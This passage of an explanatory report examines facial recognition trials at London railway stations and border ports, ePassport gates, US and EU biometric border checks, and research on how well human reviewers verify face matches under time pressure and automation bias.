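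Detection is a different matter, because the absence of correct alerts has two possible explanations. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist came through the zone, or perhaps they did and the system missed them. If the system recognises listed people at a rate *T*, and people on the list pass *n* times, the chance that it misses them every time is

(1 − *T*)^*n*

assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. At the 79% detection rate from the laboratory's test, one pass would go unnoticed 21% of the time and two passes about 4% of the time. So if the software worked as well in the stations as it did in the test, probably no more than one or two listed people walked past in six months.

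It may have worked less well. Ten passes without an alert would be plausible if the detection rate were about 25%, and old custody photographs, crowds and lowered heads could all reduce it. The average flow of 80 faces a minute is also in the range where the laboratory found that crowding reduced detection.

The Blue Watchlist tests could help settle the question. If the cameras recognised, say, 80 of every 100 volunteers who walked past, a shortage of listed people would become the likelier explanation. Under the policy, staff are to record and report this detection rate, but it is not on the list of results to publish after each deployment. The rate would probably somewhat overstate how well the cameras recognise listed people, since the volunteers know about the camera and may have recent photographs on file.

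The trial shows almost nothing about the officers' review. The published totals don't show whether the operator dismissed the false alert or an officer discovered the mistake only after approaching the passenger. Even a correct dismissal would prove little, because an operator who catches only half of all false alerts would still have a 50% chance of catching this one.

### Results elsewhere

The Home Office had already tried live face recognition at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Dublin, between 10 and 29 November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, there were eight deployments, with one or two cameras and up to 4,868 people on the watchlist. The match threshold was 0.64, as on the railway. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, and the Home Office counted two interventions, one arrest or other "disposal" and no incorrect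 alerts.

Holyhead had a much smaller crowd and a more specific reason to expect the people on its list. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* explains that intelligence suggested some people were returning to the UK through Ireland in breach of deportation orders. The port produced one alert for roughly every 3,750 faces, compared with one for more than 500,000 in London. With so few passengers, the absence of errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. A system that falsely matched 1 person in 2,500 would still have about a 5% chance of scanning 7,500 faces without a mistake.

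The Home Office returned for three days in February 2026 with a list of 6,535 people and found no matches. Officers made two arrests, but the Home Office did not explain whether or how the arrests were connected with the cameras. The six-day trial in November cost £50,000, or about £7 per face, compared with about 64p on the railway.

Larger deployments outside transport are a more revealing comparison. Police in Western Australia used NeoFace M40, the algorithm British Transport Police use, with 100 cameras at 43 locations. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* reports 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. In Southampton, England, four deployments produced 20 confirmed alerts, according to Biometric Update.

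| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | None from alerts |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 2 | 0 | 1 arrest or other disposal |
| Holyhead, February 2026 | Thousands | 0 | 0 | 2, connection unexplained |
| Southampton | 61,394 | 20 confirmed | Not given | 9 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 |

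The London trial would have produced about 160 correct alerts at Southampton's rate and about 100 at the Western Australian rate. The Australian trial shows that the same algorithm can find listed people in public places. It identified 146 registered sex offenders, whom police can expect to encounter in a city. British Transport Police were looking for fewer people, who were harder to find, and the length and makeup of their list are the most obvious explanation for the lack of correct alerts in London. Camera positions, crowding and thresholds may also have differed, so a detection problem in the stations is still possible.

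### Whether to continue

Professional Security's *Facial Recognition on London Underground* reports that Chief Superintendent Chris Casey, who leads the project, said the August extension into the Underground would let the force assess the cameras in a different setting and refine their use.

*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes a statement in which the force acknowledged that no alert had led to a confirmed match and said it had set a high threshold to reduce mistaken identifications. According to CNews, the force also told reporters that it had started with a more limited watchlist. Those are fair reasons for a low number of alerts, so the force can still learn something by continuing, provided that it changes the list or measures detection properly. Another few months with the same settings and a similar list would mostly confirm what it already knows.

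The force also pointed to 13 arrests that officers made during the deployments, for offences including theft and breaches of criminal behaviour orders, which are court orders restricting repeat offenders. Officers arrested four people because they were wanted by other forces. British Transport Police rightly did not count these arrests as results of face recognition, but the arrests suggest that wanted people and people under court orders were in or near the stations while the cameras were running.

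People under criminal behaviour orders can qualify for the watchlist, but the force has not said whether those arrested were on it. If they were, the cameras may have missed them, or they may never have entered the zone. Otherwise, a broader list might have helped. The force would learn more about the system by finding out whether they were listed than by counting the faces scanned.

The force also said that crime had fallen during the deployments, which it attributed to the broader policing operation and the larger number of officers. If so, the fall supports sending officers to stations. To find out whether the cameras reduce crime further, the force would have to compare these deployments with similar ones that had officers but no cameras.

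Transport for London, which runs the Underground, supports the trial because of sexual offences on public transport. In a survey it cites, 116 of 150 girls aged 13 to 16 said they had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour on a journey involving public transport in the past year. Finding known offenders could reduce the problem. But the cameras can find an offender only if the police have already identified him and put his photograph on the list, so they offer no direct help with a man nobody has reported.

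Big Brother Watch sees the results as a reason to stop. Its director, Silkie Carlo, spoke of a "100 per cent fail rate" in Professional Security's report. That figure is correct as a share of alerts, but there was only one alert, and the error rate per face scanned was extremely low. Her colleague Jasleen Chaggar makes a stronger point in Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout*, saying that the pilot did not make Londoners safer and that the force should drop the technology. More than 500,000 scans are a real intrusion, even if a computer deletes the data at once, and so far the force has made no arrest from an alert that might justify it.

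Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, is less inclined to blame the software. He told reporters that the outcome depends on the location, the time of day, the watchlist and the chance that listed people are present. In *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, he adds that ordinary cameras keep pictures of everyone, whereas live face recognition discards nearly all of them. He now works for a company that supplies face recognition to shops, as CNews notes, so he has an interest in the technology's reputation. His explanation still fits the Australian figures better than the view that the software doesn't work.

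Jaffer describes a poll of Londoners, commissioned by a face verification company, in which 70% supported some police use of face recognition but two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people.

The force has promised a full assessment when the trial ends. The totals quoted by Sampson and the campaigners cover only February to July, so they leave out the Underground deployments.

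### An earlier trial with more alerts

An older London trial is more useful for studying what officers do with alerts, because its software produced enough of them to count. Fussey and Murray, researchers from the University of Essex, attended six Metropolitan Police deployments and describe them in *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* (2019).

Of the 42 alerts analysed, operators rejected 16 as not credible. Officers set out to stop the people in the other 26 cases but lost 4 of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 8 were on the watchlist and 14 were not.

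The operators' review improved accuracy, since 36% of the stops were correct, whereas 19% of all alerts were known to be correct. But at least 14 false alerts got past the operators. Even if all 16 rejections were right, the operators caught just over half of the false alerts. Nobody can check those rejections because the people involved were not stopped.

The Metropolitan Police used older software, so these proportions cannot predict the results of the railway trial. Operators may also find it harder to reject the few false alerts that remain at a higher threshold, because two people must look more alike to the software before it reports a match.

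Better software also does little to help an officer push through a crowd. In the earlier trial, officers lost about one in seven of the people they wanted to stop. British Transport Police would presumably record such a case in its published results as an "unconfirmed true alert", meaning the match looked right to the operator but no officer managed to check it.

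## How border and boarding gates redirect travellers

In the earlier London trial, some of the people officers wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd. That is much less likely at a passport gate, where the traveller has to wait for a barrier to open. The gate also processes most travellers without an officer's help, so staff concentrate on the people it turns away and on noticing its mistakes.

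### From passport to open gate

A British ePassport gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip, checks the document itself and looks for the traveller on government watchlists. It also tests for spoofing, an attempt to trick the camera (with a printed photograph, for instance). Neal (2022) explains in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that a traveller who fails any of these tests has to see an officer. The inspection ran from June 2020 to January 2021.

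Honest travellers can fail at any stage. Most of the reasons in the table come from the UK government's advice page, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*.

| Stage | What the gate does | Why an honest traveller may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Reads the details page and checks the passport | The passport is in a cover, open at the wrong page or not pressed down |
| Chip | Reads the stored photograph and details | The chip is damaged |
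| Live photograph | Photographs the face and tests for spoofing | The traveller looks away or wears a hat, glasses or a mask |
| Face comparison | Compares the score with the match threshold | The traveller's appearance has changed since the passport photograph |
| Watchlist and permission | Looks up the traveller's details in government records | A record is out of date, or an electronic travel permission is missing |

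The watchlist check at a gate compares the personal details on the chip, not the face as on a station concourse. The software has a separate threshold for how closely those details must match a watchlist entry. At the time of the inspection, the gates used a watchlist system from 1995, and its managers could find no record of any change to that threshold. Border Force has since replaced the system.

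If a traveller passes every test, the gate opens without an officer making a decision about them. British and Irish citizens need no permission to enter, so the gate only confirms their identity. For a visitor from the United States or Japan, walking through the gate grants permission to stay for six months. According to an explanatory note to the 2010 rules, quoted by Neal, such travellers receive no notice of this permission. If anyone later questions it, the traveller has to show when and how they entered.

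At the time of the inspection, a message on the screen prompted an officer to check that each child aged 12 to 17 was with an adult before authorising the child.

A gate can also identify a traveller correctly and still admit them on the wrong terms. Some people coming for short creative jobs, for example, need a stamp from an officer. The government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* tells anyone who uses a gate by mistake to find an officer before leaving the port.

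### Wrong referrals and wrong admissions

A wrong referral usually delays the traveller. The officer at the desk has the passport and the person in front of them, so they can correct a mistake fairly easily. But the traveller arrives under suspicion, because Border Force instructs officers to assume that anyone the gate rejects may be an impostor. According to the same instructions, up to 75% of rejections are due to failed face recognition.

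These delays may affect some groups more than others. A Home Office manager told inspectors that the department knew of research suggesting that such algorithms reject more people of colour. The problem had become more noticeable as more nationalities used the gates, because suppliers had developed older algorithms with mainly European faces. Children aged 12 to 17 had the highest failure rate of any eligible group, probably because their faces had changed since their passport photograph was taken.

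A wrong admission can be more serious because it may let in someone an officer would have refused, or a trafficked child travelling on another child's passport. It is also harder to correct, since the person may have left the airport within minutes.

The Home Office sets the match threshold with both false matches and false rejections in mind. A manager said the aim was to keep rejections to a number the referral desk can handle while remaining confident that the border is secure. The target was to refer fewer than 8% of travellers for any reason, or fewer than 80,000 in every million. If three-quarters of those referrals were for failed face checks, that would be up to 60,000 per million travellers.

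A new algorithm was expected to do far better, wrongly rejecting fewer than 0.1% of rightful passport holders, according to a planning document that inspectors saw. The document put wrong admissions at "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)", but 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, so one of the figures is wrong by a factor of ten.

Either rate would be low, but such figures normally come from comparing people with strangers chosen at random. An impostor has a better chance of getting through with the passport of someone who looks similar. One officer told inspectors that, on very rare occasions, somebody in a family travelling together got through on a relative's passport.

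Failed face checks are only one reason travellers are sent to an officer. Israel gives the example of a system that could verify 98% of travellers but process only 85% of them in practice. Age limits and immigration rules require others to see an officer, and a better algorithm would not change that.

The Home Office gave inspectors records of 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let somebody through in error. Gate failures caused most of them, and passengers, officers or airport staff caused the rest. The number is tiny compared with the millions of people who use the gates each year, but it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

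The same difficulty came up during the pandemic, when some passengers got through with their masks on. Managers were not worried, because every passenger they had recorded doing this was the rightful passport holder. These cases show that the algorithm could recognise a partly covered face, but they provide little evidence of how often a masked impostor would succeed.

### The people around the gates

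Border Force divides the work between three kinds of officer. A monitoring officer watches the gates on a screen, a referrals officer deals with the people the gates reject, and a roving officer looks for trafficking and other concerns in the queue. Airports usually also provide hosts who show passengers how to use the machines.

Under the operating rules, staff must not open the gates unless a monitoring officer and a referrals officer are both present, where local arrangements require both. Ports without a dedicated referrals officer need a written local procedure for handling rejected travellers. The system does not work unless someone is logged in at the monitoring desk.

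At larger ports, one monitoring officer can be responsible for ten gates. The limit was five until 2017, when Border Force automated more of the officer's decisions so each gate would need less attention. The officer watches for two people entering together, follows up watchlist matches and reports faults.

The rules recommend no more than 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and set a maximum of an hour. Neal reports that staff told the inspectors stints of two or three hours were not uncommon. One officer still felt effective after three or four hours, while another found it difficult to concentrate after two. These accounts show that Border Force was not following its own precaution against tiredness, though they do not measure performance.

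New monitoring officers typically learned the job from a colleague in about an hour. The pandemic largely prevented the inspectors from watching the gates in use, so these findings rely on interviews and documents.

Officers could find it difficult to act on watchlist matches in time. Some customs staff and counter-terrorism police thought the only sure way to catch a particular passenger was to have a colleague sit beside the monitoring officer and watch for them. The Home Office pointed out that police and customs could phone to have someone added to the watchlist at short notice. It also blacked out much of this part of the published report, so readers cannot tell how serious the weakness was.

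Hosts may have made as much difference to honest travellers as the algorithm did. Border Force staff said that the hosts cut referrals by half, which is plausible given how many failures come from a hat or a badly placed passport. Heathrow withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020 to save money. Several passengers then entered the gates carrying babies, which the rules forbid, and officers had to stop them. Border Force closed the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September. The gates reopened two days later, after the airport assigned four or five of its own employees to help.

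### The inspectors return

In May 2023 the inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted and could finally watch the gates operating. The Home Office had accepted the one-hour limit on monitoring and considered the matter closed. But at Stansted, inspectors saw officers monitor the gates for an hour and 45 minutes, and rostered stints were usually about 90 minutes. An officer at Luton had been at the desk for almost two hours.

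Communication was poor as well. A referrals officer at Heathrow discovered that a passenger was the subject of an alert, but the officer had neither a radio nor a desk telephone. A monitoring officer called a manager on his own mobile, and the manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. The passenger was already at the desk, which made the delay less dangerous than it would be on a station concourse. But the officer had to leave the desk to deal with the alert, and at Stansted inspectors saw officers leave desks without closing the barriers.

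Many referrals at Luton and Stansted came from outdated immigration records rather than face matching. After Britain left the European Union, EU citizens living there had to apply for permission to stay. Some had an application refused and a later one accepted, but the old refusal stayed on the system, so the gates kept sending them to an officer. The officer had to question each of them and often detained them briefly while making enquiries. Luton often needed up to four referrals officers, and Stansted had six on duty during the visit. Deleting the old refusals promptly would have helped these travellers more than changing the match threshold.

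The referrals desks have face comparison equipment to help officers detect impostors, but the inspectors never saw anyone use it. This may be because most referrals came from old immigration records, which would have given officers less reason to use it.

Before 2021, managers received figures showing how many travellers had failed the face check, carried unreadable documents, used the gate incorrectly or been ineligible. The new watchlist system gave the officer at the desk a reason for each rejection, but managers received only the total. They could see that referrals had risen but not why, so they didn't know whether to call an engineer, ask for more hosts or complain about the records.

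The visit also showed why somebody needs to watch the machines. The exit doors of one gate at Stansted stuck open, so a passenger could have walked through. A monitoring officer noticed at once, left the desk and stopped the passenger until a colleague had confirmed that the gate had admitted them properly. Border Force guidance tells monitoring officers not to leave their station, but leaving it here prevented a possible breach.

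Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". Three airports on three days is a small sample, and ICIBI also describes alert, well-motivated officers who understood their jobs. The evidence for long monitoring stints is stronger, because officers at all three airports reported them and rosters at Luton confirmed them.

In July 2026, the government lowered the minimum age for using the gates to eight, according to *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*. Younger children's faces change quickly, so these children will probably fail the face check more often than adults. If a monitoring officer still has to authorise each child, school holidays will also add to that officer's work.

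### Leaving the passport in a pocket

The trial at Manchester Airport in October 2025 used the existing gates without the passport reader. Phil Douglas of Border Force said that it had "considerably reduced" processing times, though Biometric Update's account gives no figures for speed or errors. *About Face*, by the immigration lawyers' association ILPA, reports that the government had already tried the idea at seaports at the end of 2024. The Connexion's *Facial recognition set to replace passports for Britons travelling from France* reports that the cameras in a port trial could photograph people through a car windscreen and were linked to a government database of British and Irish passport photographs.

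If a gate searches a database of photographs instead of reading a passport, the risk of a false match grows with the size of the database, as it does with a watchlist. The example below assumes that the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers.

| Photographs searched | Chance of a false match for someone who isn't in the database |
|---|---|
| 1, from a passport | 1 in 1,000,000 |
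| 200, from one flight | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20,000, from a day's arrivals | About 1 in 50 |
| 50 million, from a national database | Almost certain |

Searching a whole national database would need a much stricter threshold, which would send more honest travellers to an officer. The system could instead search only the people whom airlines expect to arrive that day. In the accounts by Biometric Update and the UK Government's *Border and immigration systems*, neither Douglas nor the government says which method Manchester used.

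Travellers who are in the database face a smaller risk than the table suggests. Their own photograph will normally score higher than a stranger's, so a system that picks the highest score will usually find the right record. The risk is greater when their own photograph is old and someone else in the database looks very much like them.

A passport gate can wrongly admit an impostor only if that person has someone else's passport. A gate that searches a database instead could admit a person with no document and no right to enter, because their face happened to match that of someone entitled to enter. Smugglers could not rely on this, since the person could not choose whom to match, but the system would need to guard against it.

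Matching a traveller to the wrong record could also make later checks wrong, including the watchlist check. If the gate takes the traveller's name from the matched record, it will check the wrong name when a wanted person matches somebody else's record. An innocent traveller who matches a wanted person's record could face questions meant for that person.

A missed match is easier to correct. The government still tells travellers to carry their passports, so an officer can ask for the passport and go back to comparing the traveller's face with its photograph. This requires enough officers at the desks, even if the new gates work well on most days.

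The Home Office was still reviewing the Manchester results when it announced that more ports would get the technology from late 2026. Its travel guide now lists "contactless travel" at participating airports for everyone whose nationality allows them to use the gates, a much broader group than the British travellers in the trial. The government holds passport photographs of its own citizens, but for foreign visitors it presumably has to use those from visa and travel permission applications.

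### Boarding a flight in the United States

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) already compares travellers' faces without relying on the passports they carry. A camera at the departure gate photographs the passenger, and CBP's Traveler Verification Service then searches a small gallery of pictures assembled from passport, visa and flight records, according to Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system*. The small gallery keeps false matches rare, as the table above shows for a single flight.

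If the search succeeds, the airline or a CBP officer receives a "clear" result. If it fails, somebody has to inspect the passenger's documents by hand. The result goes to whoever is running the gate, so the first check will presumably often fall to airline staff, who also have to get the flight out on time.

The governing rule, the Federal Register's *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), took effect on 26 December 2025 and allows CBP to photograph all foreign nationals as they enter or leave the United States. Earlier regulations limited exit checks to pilot programmes and particular ports. According to MIT's *DHS Announces Final Rule to Implement Biometric Entry/Exit Program*, American citizens can still take part voluntarily or ask for a manual check instead.

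Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors* reports CBP's claim that it now uses face comparison for most international passengers, at departure gates or inspection booths. The check takes only a few seconds in most cases, according to *CBP expands biometric exit controls* (2026) on the law firm blog EB-5 Insights.

The share of passengers whose match fails is less clear. CBP said its algorithm must be at least 97% accurate, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025), so the actual failure rate may be well below 3%. CBP also said its operational data showed no difference in performance between demographic groups, although the US Commission on Civil Rights had reported that face recognition disproportionately affects marginalised groups.

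Even a 3% failure rate could matter at a busy gate. On a flight with 300 passengers, nine would need a manual check, which would take one employee 18 minutes at two minutes each. That is manageable if the failures are spread across boarding and a second employee can keep the queue moving. But a passenger who arrives just before the doors close needs an employee to be free immediately, and staff in a hurry may examine the passport less carefully.

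A gate may also fail to match a passenger because their photograph is missing from the gallery. This could happen to someone who changes flights at the last minute, if the flight records have not been updated. An unmatched passenger is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

### Europe's queues

Border checks under the European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) can take too long. The system records short-stay visitors from outside the EU as they enter and leave the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. It began replacing passport stamps in October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026.

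At a typical airport, a new visitor goes to a kiosk that takes fingerprints and a photograph. The visitor then goes through an automatic gate or to a border officer, according to Antena 3's *Soluția simplă a aeroporturilor la problemele cu EES*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico. If the kiosks fail, officers have to collect the information themselves. On later trips, the system compares the traveller with the record from the first trip.

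The European Commission, which runs the policy, told reporters that registration takes about 70 seconds and causes most visitors no great difficulty. Yet between summer 2025 and 2026, the longest waits rose from 60 minutes to 120 at Frankfurt, from 80 to 120 at Amsterdam, and from 31 to 60 at Munich. These figures come from the company Qsensor, via the Financial Times and Novyny.LIVE's *Черги на кордоні ЄС* (2026). Airports Council International, the airports' trade body, reported waits of up to five hours in June.

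Queues can be long even if each registration takes only 70 seconds. Suppose an airport has six kiosks, which at that speed can handle about 309 people an hour. If 400 arrive every hour for three hours, about 270 people will still be queuing at the end, and the last of them will wait nearly an hour. If two kiosks break down, that wait grows to almost three hours.

The delay can harm these travellers, who have not failed a face match, more than a wrong referral at a quiet gate would. In April, a flight from Milan to Manchester left without more than 100 of its passengers, according to Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update*. Ingham (2026), *Stop pretending the EU's new border system works, airports chief tells politicians*, quotes Stefan Schulte, president of the European airports' association, warning of a "complete collapse". He speaks for airports that want the rules relaxed, but the missed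 flights support his complaint about delays.

The Commission points to the system's results. By September, the system had recorded 180 million border crossings and 60,000 refusals of entry, including more than 1,700 people described as security threats, according to the Russian outlet APN in *Биометрия удвоила число опозданий на рейсы в Европе* (2026). That is one refusal for every 3,000 crossings. This is not a failure rate for face recognition, because officers refuse people for many reasons and presumably let in most travellers whose face match fails.

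In July the EU rejected requests for a general suspension of the new EES immigration rules but acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). The rules already let border authorities stop collecting biometric data when queues became too long, and Antena 3 lists Paris, Amsterdam, Frankfurt, Brussels and Milan among the places that did so. The summer exemption was due to end on 6 September, but Rzeczpospolita's *Problemy z EES. Dziewięć państw może czasowo wrócić do ręcznych kontroli granicznych* reports that nine countries may still return to manual checks and stamps until their systems work properly.

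Macdonald (2026) notes in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that when the system is off, officers still examine passports but don't take visitors' fingerprints or photographs. This gets people to their flights but skips a check that, the Commission says, has exposed identity fraud that would probably have gone undetected. Such fraud may therefore be easier on busy days. Visitors who have never registered will have to do so on a later trip, so switching the system off postpones part of the queue.

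## How well people check a face match in seconds

When a European border post switches off its biometric system, officers go back to comparing each visitor with a passport photograph by eye. Most adults can recognise a friend even in a poor photograph, but they are bad at matching a stranger's face. Two photographs of the same stranger can look like different people if the light, expression or camera angle changes, and two strangers can look like the same person if they are photographed in similar conditions.

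Psychologists usually measure this skill by showing people pairs of photographs and asking whether both show the same person. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015), in *Face matching in a long task*, put the usual error rate at 10% to 20%, even with good photographs taken on the same day. The rate rises when the photographs are taken months apart, as a custody picture and a station camera image usually would be. People may not expect these errors, because they judge the task by their success with faces they know.

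### Working against the clock

A border officer with a queue can spend longer on a difficult face and make up the time on easier ones. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, reproduced these conditions in a laboratory. They asked 40 students to judge 200 pairs of faces, half of them mismatched. Displays below the faces showed how many pairs remained and whether the student had fallen behind the target average time per pair. The target fell from 10 seconds to 2 for half the students and rose from 2 to 10 for the rest.

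The students coped fairly well with the time targets. In one group, accuracy fell from 87% to 84% as the target tightened. In the other, it was 83% at 2 seconds and 90% at 10 seconds. In a second experiment, 60 new students each had a constant target. They were right 85.6% of the time at 4 seconds, 85.4% at 2 seconds and 75.5% at 1 second. Six of the 20 students with the one-second target could not keep up with it.

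In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), 80 students compared portraits with student identity card pictures taken at least three months earlier. Only 15 of the 200 pairs were mismatched. The students made more errors with targets of 4 or 2 seconds per pair than with a target of 10 seconds. With the 2-second target, they recognised only 58% of mismatched pairs, when guessing would have caught about half. In a repeat with 60 students, the figure was 54% with both the 4-second and 2-second targets, and the students had become more inclined to answer "same". The researchers suggest that accuracy suffers when the average time per pair falls below about 4 seconds.

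The four-second target raised the overall error rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points. But the students answered in about 3 seconds when they had 8, and in the 2016 experiments the average stayed below 2.5 seconds even when 10 were available. These results suggest that a minimum review time, which British Transport Police do not set, would not by itself make operators look more carefully.

### After a thousand faces

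Long sessions harmed performance more than tight time targets did. In the first experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, students recognised 74% of mismatched pairs in the first block of 40 and 53% in the last. Their accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66% to 81%, so they were becoming more likely to answer "same" whatever they saw. The order of the time targets cannot explain this, because half the students started with the slowest and half with the fastest. In the second experiment, the fall on mismatched pairs was smaller and not statistically significant.

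Britain's Border Force suggested two remedies, which Alenezi and colleagues tested over 1,000 pairs. One group of 25 students took a five-minute break after every 200 pairs, with magazines to read. Another 25 moved to a different booth instead. Neither stopped the decline. In the group with breaks, accuracy on mismatched pairs was 73% around the first break, 60% around the fourth and close to 50% at the end. By then the students were working so fast that they had a minute's rest for every two minutes of work.

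The groups were small, and the students saw the same 200 pairs five times, which may have made the task unusually tedious. The direction of the error is still a concern for passport control, because an impostor's face and the photo in a borrowed passport are a mismatched pair. A short rest did not help these students tell faces apart, though shorter monitoring stints at the gates may help officers notice other problems.

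### An answer already on the screen

An operator who receives an alert knows the software's conclusion before looking at the faces. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own evidence contradicts it. Fysh and Bindemann studied this bias in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) by printing "same", "different" or "unresolved" beside each pair of faces. The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%.

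Thirty students were told to ignore the labels, and another 30 were told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs they judged correctly.

| Instruction | Type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Matching | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Mismatched | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully | Matching | 85% | 74% | 66% |
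| Check carefully | Mismatched | 70% | 69% | 48% |

A third group saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the session and, at the start, learned after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared, accuracy was lower than with right labels, by 25 percentage points on matching pairs and 39 points on mismatched pairs. An operator who has seen weeks of correct alerts is in a similar position. The 39-point figure is imprecise because each of the 30 students saw only one mismatched pair with a wrong label in the last third of the session.

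Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might distract people from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found a different explanation. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. Some volunteers saw no labels. For the others, each pair carried the label "same person" in half the booklets and "different people" in the other half.

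Let *H* be the share of matching pairs that people call the same person, and *F* the share of mismatched pairs that they call the same person. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, turns these into two measures:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The measure *d′* is how well a person tells matching pairs from mismatched ones. The measure *c* is how much resemblance a person requires before answering "same", which corresponds to the software's match threshold.

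| Label | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in *d′* were within the margin of error, but *c* changed clearly between the two labels. The volunteers could apparently tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they accepted a weaker resemblance when the label was "same person". It made no difference whether they believed the label came from a computer or a human, although more of them distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

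Every watchlist alert in effect carries the label "same person", so this bias makes operators more likely to approach the passenger. The bias may be stronger when part of the face is hidden. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. A winter scarf could plausibly have the same effect.

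### Two seconds, five seconds or ten

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) combined a time limit with advice from a machine. Their 129 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatched. They saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds each, 26 for 5 and 26 for 10.

The faces then disappeared, and the participant answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence. Next, the participant saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Neither of the participant's answers had a time limit.

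A real algorithm had classified all 78 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed its answer on the six pairs closest to its threshold, two at each time limit, so the simulated system was correct on 92.3% of pairs. They told the participants this figure.

The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The improvement was significantly larger for pairs shown for 2 seconds than for those shown for 10. With the advice, accuracy was 77.6% at 2 seconds, 79.3% at 5 and 79.8% at 10, so the advice made up for most of the accuracy lost to shorter viewing. But a participant who had copied the system's answers would have scored 92.3%.

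Participants also relied on the system more when they had less time. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds. The difference is partly because their first answers were worse at 2 seconds and so disagreed with the system more often.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants were less accurate after seeing its advice than in their first answers. Accuracy fell by 44% with a 2-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more of the machine's errors when they had less time. Accuracy did fall more at the two shorter limits, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29). The experiment had only two such pairs at each time limit, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

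Participants seemed to have little idea when to trust the system. They switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and they were wrong, and roughly four times in ten when it was wrong and they were right. They were misled less often when they were confident. When the system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess changed it to agree with the system on 33% of pairs, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

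An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern but no statistically significant effects. The researchers think its participants were already too accurate for the advice to make much difference. The later result may therefore apply mainly to difficult comparisons, the ones that most need a reviewer.

### Trained staff

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found that passport officers did no better than students on a face recognition system the officers used every day. The software searches a large database for the faces most like a passport applicant's, and the officer decides whether any of them is the same person. The students made errors on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children.

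Picking one face from eight close resemblances is harder than judging a single pair, so these error rates do not apply directly to an alert. The comparison between the groups is more useful because it shows that daily practice is not enough to make someone good at the task. At work, officers who wrongly accept an impostor seldom find out, so they have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Some people are much better than average at comparing faces. According to Hua and colleagues, facial examiners, specialists with extensive training in the task, reliably outperform novices. However, examiners often have far more time than an operator on a concourse. Howard and colleagues describe another group, super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability. On difficult pairs, super-recognisers also require a closer resemblance before answering "same". A police force could test applicants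 and choose operators who are good at the task, which looks more promising than relying on experience.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, also found large differences between people. Their 94 participants saw advice from an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. Their average score was lower, but between 30 and 40 people beat the algorithm, depending on what the researchers told them about its accuracy. This is limited evidence for teamwork, since 30 people also beat the algorithm's score in the part of the test where they had no advice.

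### When one kind of pair is rare

Most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, but at a passport gate nearly every pair matches. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, reports that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether 20% of the pairs were mismatched or 20% matched. The study also tested a 10% share.

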